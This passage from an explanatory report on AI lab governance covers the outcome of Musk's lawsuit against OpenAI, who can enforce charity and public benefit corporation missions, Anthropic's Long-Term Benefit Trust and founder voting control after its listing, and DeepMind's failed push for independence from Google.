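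She was already unsure about this in March 2025, when she refused to halt the restructuring because the existence of a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she also indicated that she would be inclined to block the conversion if a trust existed, Fortune (2025) reports.

The second claim was unjust enrichment, keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires giving it back. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves from a company built on charitable gifts. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. That is about thirty times the $1 billion he had wondered about in 2017.

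Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. Microsoft's investments up to 2023 entitled it to returns of up to $92 billion before any annual increases. To win, Musk had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of a breach. His best evidence was a 2018 email in which its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had confirmed in each investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else. The judge thought the evidence strong enough for a trial, which requires much less than proving the claim.

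Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure and make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over their gains. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts the sum at up to $150 billion, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives $134 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to Musk. But he had founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and a court order dismantling OpenAI's business would have helped xAI regardless of who received the money.

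OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit permanently, that Musk had known about and supported plans for a for-profit arm, and that he sued because he had failed to get control. Its lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Even if that was Musk's motive, it would not settle the legal question, since a competitor can also be a donor whose conditions the charity ignored.

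### Three weeks in Oakland

The trial opened in the last week of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into a liability phase followed by a remedies phase, and had limited the nine jurors to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. American judges traditionally decide claims of this type themselves, so the jury's verdict would not bind her.

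Much of the testimony concerned the founders' intentions. Musk told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI, and that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him. Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, did not support his account of the founding commitments. Former directors testified about Altman's dismissal in 2023. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that after 2019 OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell", moving its staff and intellectual property into the company. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that Musk had given his money without conditions and therefore had no charitable trust to enforce.

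The jurors never had to choose between these accounts, because they first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. Such a claim expires a fixed number of years after the claimant discovers the wrong, or should have discovered it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. If Musk knew enough to sue over the charitable trust before August 2021, for example, he had waited too long.

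There was a good deal of evidence that Musk had known. He had testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither message, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that he, Musk, had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

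Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he understood the extent of the change only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. He had some support for this too. Altman wrote in a March 2019 message that investors were clear that they "should never expect a profit", yet investors and employees could collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received any of the excess. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of this limit, or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the company. In January she had thought the question close enough to leave for trial.

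On 18 May, the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted it as the court's own decision and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

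The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduces, shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. Once they found the claims late, they had no reason to consider whether a charitable trust existed or had been breached, so the verdict leaves Musk's accusation against Altman and Brockman unresolved. In practice, the verdict was still a complete victory for OpenAI, which kept its new structure and now faces one fewer obstacle to a stock market listing.

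Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. A losing party normally has to wait until the court has decided the whole case, and other parts of this one were still open. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal immediately. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that, as of 10 August 2026, she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal that summer was in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

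If Musk's appeal goes ahead, he will be challenging a finding about what he knew and when, and higher courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. The jury's unanimity may help OpenAI less than it seems to, because the verdict was advisory and the appeal judges would be reviewing Gonzalez Rogers's own decision. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

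The open parts of the case concern competition, not the mission. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding its competitors. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. OpenAI also has counterclaims. In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate.

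### Suing over a charity's mission

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in a case about a college of osteopathic medicine, the state's supreme court accepted that an attorney general cannot watch every charity and allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees. It did not let the general public sue because it wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

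For a long time, it was unclear whether donors could sue to enforce the terms of their gifts. Under the second edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, the person who created a charitable trust could not enforce it, a rule the third edition reversed in 2012. California courts had already let some donors sue. In a 2005 case, a foundation had funded a professorship of heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that the holder do basic research. The university took the money but did not appoint a qualified person, and the court let the foundation sue even though the attorney general could have done so.

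Gonzalez Rogers relied on these authorities when she held that Musk could sue. OpenAI objected that he had given through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts whose donors get an immediate tax deduction, give up ownership of the money and then advise on where it should go. She replied that the funds had followed Musk's advice, and that a different rule would leave many charitable trusts enforceable only by officials. OpenAI also argued that the California statute did not apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware. She disagreed because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California.

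Gonzalez Rogers twice ruled in Musk's favour on whether donors have the right to challenge such a conversion. The Next Web describes the question as unanswered, which is true in the sense that no appeal court has ruled on it in this case. Another judge could follow or reject her reasoning.

Even on her view, few donors could do what Musk did. A donor needs evidence that the gift was for a specific purpose, and most donors attach no conditions. The donor must also be able to pay for a long case in which any money recovered goes to the charity. The time limit is a particular problem when a charity departs from its mission gradually. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' returns were capped. By the time the changes were large enough to make a convincing case, Musk had known about the early ones for years. Filing the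 federal case six months earlier, when he first sued in state court, would probably still have been too late, since nearly all the evidence of what he knew dates from 2020 or before.

An attorney general can sue without proving, as a donor must, that he attached a condition to a gift. He can also demand documents and negotiate before going to court. But he can decide that a case is not worth bringing, or settle for less than others would like. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit and reached his own agreement with OpenAI in 2025. A donor's right to sue matters most when officials have chosen not to sue, but that is also when it is most open to abuse, because the donor may be a competitor with another reason to sue.

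### Suing over a public benefit corporation's mission

A donor such as Musk would have no claim against a company that had never been a charity. Anthropic and xAI took investments, not donations, so charitable trust law does not apply to them. In a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance three interests.

Section 367 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* allows a lawsuit to enforce the balancing requirement only if the plaintiffs own, "individually or collectively", at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 percent of outstanding shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

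In a private company worth $965 billion, the 2 percent threshold is $19.3 billion, assuming all shares have the same value. If the company listed its shares at the same valuation, the threshold would fall to $2 million, because the lower of the two figures applies. That is 9,650 times lower. The 2 percent figure matters for a listed company only if the company is worth less than $100 million.

At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the threshold is about $17 billion while the company stays private. The Foundation and Microsoft each own many times that. Brockman would also qualify, with about 3.5 percent of the company based on the value he gave in court for his stake. Sutskever, with about $7 billion, would need other shareholders to join him. The shareholders best placed to sue over a neglected mission are therefore the nonprofit that appoints the directors, the company's largest commercial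 partner and its president. At Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, the threshold is $2 million, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could reach it together.

According to Open Casebook, ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so a person with a single share can bring one. The legislature has also closed a possible gap in the rule for PBCs. Section 367's older wording, preserved in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits, so a small shareholder might have argued that the minimum didn't apply to a suit in their own name. The present wording covers individual, derivative "or any other type of action".

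A plaintiff who meets the threshold must still satisfy the other rules on derivative suits, including one that generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. A campaign group could not buy $2 million of stock after a reckless release in order to challenge it. The court would also defer heavily to the board. Directors meet their duty under section 365 if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would usually meet that standard. Delaware companies can also shield directors from paying damages for poor judgement, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance competing interests does not count as either if the directors had no conflict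 of interest.

Shareholders can also use section 367 against the mission. An investor who thinks a delayed launch sacrificed too much profit may claim that the directors failed to balance the three interests, and so may an investor who wanted a longer delay. The deferential standard should protect cautious and careless boards about equally well from these claims. Since most people buy shares to make money, complaints about lost profit seem more likely than complaints about neglected safety.

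### Why the public has no claim

An ordinary person cannot enforce the purpose of OpenAI's charity because that purpose is to benefit all of humanity. Courts look for a special interest, which someone who stands to gain or lose from AGI like everybody else does not have. The attorney general sues on everyone's behalf. Delaware's legislature explicitly excluded the public from enforcing the missions of public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under section 365, a PBC's directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the company's stated benefit or is affected by its conduct.

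People injured by a company's product can still sue under other laws. But such a case compensates for a particular harm after it has happened, and the court would not consider whether the directors had given the mission enough weight. Outsiders may not know how the directors weighed it. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

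People without a claim in a lawsuit can ask to file an amicus brief, a written argument that a judge may consider. Twelve former OpenAI employees did so in Musk's case in April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. The brief could give the judge the group's view of the mission, but it did not make them parties to the case. They therefore could not demand documents or call witnesses, and they could not appeal when the case failed because Musk had waited too long to sue.

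## Anthropic: a trust, its founders and a stock market listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). It never had a nonprofit parent, so no attorney general supervises its mission as a charitable purpose and no donor can sue over it. Shareholders still elect a PBC's directors and can replace a board that gives too little weight to profit. In response, the founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who would come to choose most of its directors.

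### A trust that elects directors

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's outside lawyers presented the public benefit corporation form as the company's first step and the trust as its main innovation. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it created Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The stock has no claim on profits, but it lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors.

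The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They receive pay but no shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Anthropic's executives picked the first five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit did.

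That resemblance worried investors when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a few months after Anthropic had set up its trust. According to TIME, they anxiously questioned Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, about the company's own structure. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, however, Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and can only choose directors who might. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The directors they choose must also consider shareholders' financial interests, as at any PBC. An Anthropic director could hardly argue, as one of OpenAI's did, that destroying the company might serve the mission, without also weighing what shareholders would lose.

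The trustees also advise the board and management, and the company must notify them before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trust could then ask its directors to stop the transaction. An earlier version of the certificate gave the trust five days' notice of a sale of half the votes, which leaves little time if it must first replace a director.

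### Seats on paper and seats filled

The trust gained the right to elect directors in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. In the spring of 2024 it could elect one of five directors. That number was due to rise to two in July and to three, a majority, in November.

The trust took longer to fill its seats. Jay Kreps, who runs the data software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. By early 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, four of which the trust could fill. Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump, took the third of these. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the fourth on 14 April 2026, about 17 months after it was due to have a majority of the board.

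The majority lasted only a few weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the board. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three. The certificate gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, a casting vote on ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for at least four months before the listing he could have decided any question that divided the two groups.

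There is no sign that they disagreed, and trustees who are content with the management may feel little urgency to recruit a seventh director. But the trust's only power is to fill seats, and if it leaves one empty until a dispute begins, that seat may be much harder to fill.

The trustees have also changed quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four in October 2026, with the fifth seat empty:

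- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Christiano, another of the five and an alignment researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left the trust in 2024 for a government post. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has a background in law and international affairs, but he is not on Lichtenberg's list either.

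### Investors with money and few votes

From early on, Anthropic kept its two largest corporate investors off its board. Amazon has no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Google was in the same position, according to court records that The New York Times reported in March 2025. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic at the time and could not own more than 15 percent.

Venture investors had more say. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and some new share issues triggered protections against dilution unless she approved them. According to loops, an earlier certificate went further, requiring either the investors' director or 61 percent of the board to approve certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement. On a board of seven, 61 percent means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have made those decisions alone. The later certificate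 dropped this rule, but loops suspects that an unpublished agreement still gave Razavi some powers.

In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that he was unhappy that this would probably enrich authoritarian rulers. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wanted investors who would earn a return but have no control over the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round, that September.

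Shares with little or no voting power make this partly defensible, since a fund that cannot elect directors cannot order the company to do anything. But a fund still has influence if it is a likely source of the next investment. Amodei conceded this in the memo, and the trust offers little protection against it because it chooses directors and does not approve investors.

### Five kinds of stock

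As Anthropic prepared to go public, its founders sought votes that new shares could not dilute. The Information reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing to give them extra voting power for the first time. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared it to the one at Palantir, a data analysis company whose founders also share a special block of votes.

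Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion and a separate private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that each founder sold about 3.4 million of roughly 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, that came to $280 million each, or nearly $2 billion for the seven. These sales may explain why NPR's figure is about $2 billion higher than the $79.4 billion the company expected to receive.

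After the listing Anthropic has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, 50.1 percent | No |
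| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of most directors | No |

Class N stock generally converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the open market, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had. These votes would dilute those of other Class A holders but would not reduce the founders' voting power, because Class A holders always share the same 49.9 percent.

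The Public Benefit Fund holds a charitable stake of 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, worth $70 billion at the offer price. Class N shares carry no votes.

Class E is the most unusual of the five. Employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. This gives more say to employees with less money to gain personally, although they may still want the shares they pledged to be worth as much as possible.

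Investors have grown used to giving up control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of unusually promising companies are in a better position to demand control, so this difference does not show that founder control improves returns.

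### Who elects each of the seven directors

Before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Preferred shareholders elected Razavi, and the trust elected the other four directors. After the listing, shareholders elect three directors in a general vote. Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of that vote, so the founders in effect choose all three.

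NPR reports that the trust appoints the other four. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises an Associated Press article, reports that the trust elects three directors directly and nominates the seventh. Nobody can appoint or remove that seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Both counts can be right, since the seventh seat belongs to the trust, subject to that consent. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this, stating that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority. Thezvi also found one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest.

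The condition matters most when the trust and the founders disagree. If the trustees came to believe that Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks, they could replace three directors with people who shared their view. The three directors the founders chose would presumably support him. The seventh director would then have the deciding vote, and the trust needs the committee's agreement to appoint or remove that director.

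The committee could also refuse every candidate. The board would then have six members, and a motion to dismiss the chief executive would fail on a three-to-three tie. On other questions, Amodei would again have the casting vote if that rule survived the listing. The trust can therefore always seat three directors, but needs the founders' cooperation to seat the fourth, who would give it a majority.

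Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations but exempts controlled companies. Anthropic counts as one because the trust's Class T share gives it power over the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the company uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominating committee, which limits the trust's power over the board.

### Why four founders can outvote everyone else

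The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, regardless of their own holdings, and a majority normally decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* concludes that any four of them control the share. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say.

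Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish the trustees' advice. Three founders like the idea and four do not, so the Class F share casts its entire 50.1 percent of the vote against it. Even if every Class A share votes in favour, including those the seven founders own personally, the proposal gets 49.9 percent and fails.

Class A holders decide when the founders cannot reach a majority, for instance because one abstains and the others split three to three. The Class F votes are then generally divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a proposal favoured by 60 percent of the Class A votes also gets 60 percent of the Class F votes and passes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, adds that this depends on a quorum and that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority.

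The seven founders also each hold about 1.6 percent of the total vote through their own Class A shares. When they agree, they cast roughly 61 percent of the vote. Yet they own only about 10 percent of the company, judging by the Public Benefit Fund's 5 percent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would reduce the founders' combined share to about 2 percent without affecting the Class F vote. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away 98 percent of their equity and keep a full say.

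There is a case for the plan. A founder who has given away most of their shares has less reason to worry about the price when a safe decision would lower it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the plan also spreads power among seven people, whereas the SpaceX listing concentrated it in Elon Musk. It also makes a hostile takeover practically impossible. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out in Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors are freer to refuse a bid, and the bidder would also have to persuade the founders.

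The weakness is that the same seven people manage the company or work for it, have known one another for years, and nobody outside their group can outvote them. Anthropic says in its prospectus that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Shareholders who come to doubt this can sell their shares but cannot vote the founders out.

### Who can end the trust

Anthropic's founders did not want an untested design to be permanent, so the original rules let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Reports before the listing put the threshold at 85 percent. According to Fortune (2026), Fried, who wrote a paper with Reiter on such guardians, took this to mean that investors could end the trust if enough of them agreed.

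The power to override the trustees did not appear in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. Under the certificate, as loops found, converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders. The power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

If the 85 percent referred to votes, outside investors could not have used the rule without support from some of the founders. The seven founders held about 25 percent of Class A stock just before the offering, more than the 15 percent needed to block an 85 percent majority. On those figures, at least three founders would have had to join nearly all the other shareholders.

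NPR describes a different rule after the listing, under which dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over a safety decision, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Popular AI describes Class E as stock that votes on specified protections.

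These accounts are consistent if the 85 percent rule applies only before the IPO and if ending the trust is one of the "limited matters" on which Class E votes. The shareholders with voting rights that NPR mentions would then include employees. The Class F share probably does not count towards the second condition, at least not with its usual 50.1 percent. If it did, seven founders who agreed would always have a majority without the employees.

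So the best reading of the current rule is that dissolving the trust requires the consent of all the founders and a majority of voting shareholders, with employees voting through Class E. NPR does not list the trustees among those who must consent. Investors therefore cannot dissolve the trust on their own, however many shares they buy, and any one founder can block its dissolution.

How much support the founders would need from other shareholders depends on the voting weight of Class E. If the second vote counted only Class A shares, the founders would hold about 22 percent of the vote and need another 28 percent from others. Employees who voted with them through Class E would reduce the votes they needed from outside investors.

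The new rule makes the trust safer from investors, since 85 percent of shareholders can no longer end it over a founder's objection. The trust is less clearly safer from the company's insiders. The founders used to need almost every large shareholder to agree with them, but now they need only a majority, which employees may help them reach. NPR puts the employees' combined equity at about $232 billion, though non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

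OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, but they reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal way to take sides. They might use it to defend the trust, and the link between Class E and charitable pledges makes that more likely. But if a long delay threatened the value of their shares, the founders and employees would both have a financial reason to resist the trustees, who own no shares.

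### Is the trust powerless or secretive?

Critics have long doubted that the trust would matter. A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investor influence. It also objects that at least one director the trust appointed has no visible focus on catastrophic risks.

The appointments give this objection some support. The trust has chosen the heads of a streaming company, a software company and a drug company, and a former government official. They know how to run or oversee large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry is used to proving a product is safe before selling it. But none of them, and none of the four trustees in October 2026, made a career in AI safety research, although AI safety comes first on the list of fields the trust is supposed to cover. Thezvi describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety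 body". Narasimhan and Liddell were the only two members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

The rules on trustees' finances also do not cover the directors they elect. Hastings has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering. Liddell proposed to buy $3 million. The trustees were to have no financial interest so that they could judge safety without thinking about the share price, but they have passed the actual decisions to directors who may own shares. The sums are small beside a founder's stake, and many investors like directors to own stock.

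The most cited evidence that the trust has made a difference concerns Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities that Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026. Gadinis told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders had helped the company hold the model back for several months, "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack."

That is evidence that the trustees give useful advice more than that they have power. They supported a decision the founders also wanted, so it is unclear what would have happened if the founders had preferred to release the model. Advice can still matter a good deal, because executives who want to wait can point to a respected outside body when sales staff or partners complain, and managers who expect questions from trustees may prepare more carefully. But advice the founders can decline has much less effect when the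 people running the company are making the mistake, which is the case the trust was created for.

The trust still has some power. It can replace three directors at will, and they can question executives, demand information, put their objections on the record and resign in public, which would be embarrassing and expensive for a listed company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* is right that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, but the trust's three directors could dismiss him if the seventh director voted with them. The founders could not then use their 50.1 percent to remove the trust's directors. They would have to dissolve the trust, which requires the agreement of all seven founders and a shareholder vote that the press would follow closely.

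The complaint about secrecy was stronger before the listing. In early October loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement, which might oblige the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Three weeks later the prospectus disclosed how many votes each class of stock carries, which committee the trust must go through to get its seventh director, and what would end the founders' control. Anthropic would not have had to disclose any of this if it had stayed private, so the listing made its governance more open in this respect.

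Outsiders still struggle to judge how well the trust works, because the trustees give their advice in private and there is no agreed measure of long-term benefit to humanity. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. There are also few precedents. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* names several listed public benefit corporations, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, but they are far smaller.

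### When the founders leave

The founders' control lasts as long as enough of them stay in Founder LLC. As members leave, those who remain keep the full 50.1 percent, so fewer people direct it. Three members would be enough to direct it if five remained, or two if three remained.

The arrangement starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment after a further 450 days. This gives the company and its shareholders about 18 months in total to prepare for a change of control. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Class E expires with Class F.

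Ordinary shareholders then gain real power for the first time, because Class A holders will elect the directors whom the founders used to choose. They will not be able to replace those directors quickly, because the board will be divided into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any year. Companies once widely used such boards to discourage takeovers, but many large American ones have abandoned them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

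The trust has no expiry date. If its Class T share is still in place, the trust will keep electing most of the board, and the founders will no longer control the nominating committee through their own directors. Thezvi expects the trust to in effect run Anthropic from then on. Its formal power would therefore be greatest after its designers had gone, perhaps many years from now, but Anthropic warns of serious dangers from AI much sooner.

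A founder's departure could also make the trust easier to dissolve. NPR reports that dissolving it requires the approval of all seven co-founders. If in practice this means only the founders who are still members, each departure removes one person who could block it.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone who does not share its mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Like any other PBC's directors, they would then answer only to shareholders.

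## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: research under a parent company or a controlling founder

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX build foundation models, but no nonprofit or trust elects their directors to protect a mission, and none of the three is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk's xAI has belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

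| Developer | Legal form | Who can choose most directors | Directors' duty to a stated mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | None |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk | None |
| OpenAI | PBC | The OpenAI Foundation | Mission first on safety, a balance on other matters |
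| Anthropic | PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which needs the founders' cooperation to fill its fourth seat | A balance |

Of the three labs, DeepMind came closest to having independent oversight. Its founders wanted a legal structure that no single company controlled, and they negotiated with Google for years to get one.

### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. The founders' conditions for the sale included a degree of independence from Google and a headquarters in London, according to *Book Review*, an article about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Press reports have long said that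 the conditions also included an ethics board and a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology.

DeepMind could not enforce these promises, because Google now owned it and controlled its budget. Google never announced who sat on the ethics board. The founders therefore tried to write their independence into DeepMind's legal form. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had considered, among other ideas, a structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI.

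In the spring of 2021, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations had ended without giving DeepMind a more autonomous structure. He said an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its applications, and that senior Google executives would hold most of the seats. Most of the reviewers would therefore work for the company that stood to profit from the research.

Google had a reasonable case for refusing. It had covered DeepMind's losses for years, and under a nonprofit structure it might have kept funding a laboratory it could no longer direct. Google's money also benefited DeepMind's scientists. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits it with letting them do speculative research without worrying much about revenue, which led to major discoveries. The best known is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which Hassabis and his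 colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

DeepMind was also in a weaker position because it sold itself to Google before asking for some control back. OpenAI had a nonprofit board before it had investors, and Anthropic created its trust while it was still raising money from investors who could decline the terms. DeepMind's founders could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the company, its technology and most of its staff.

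### The merger with Google Brain

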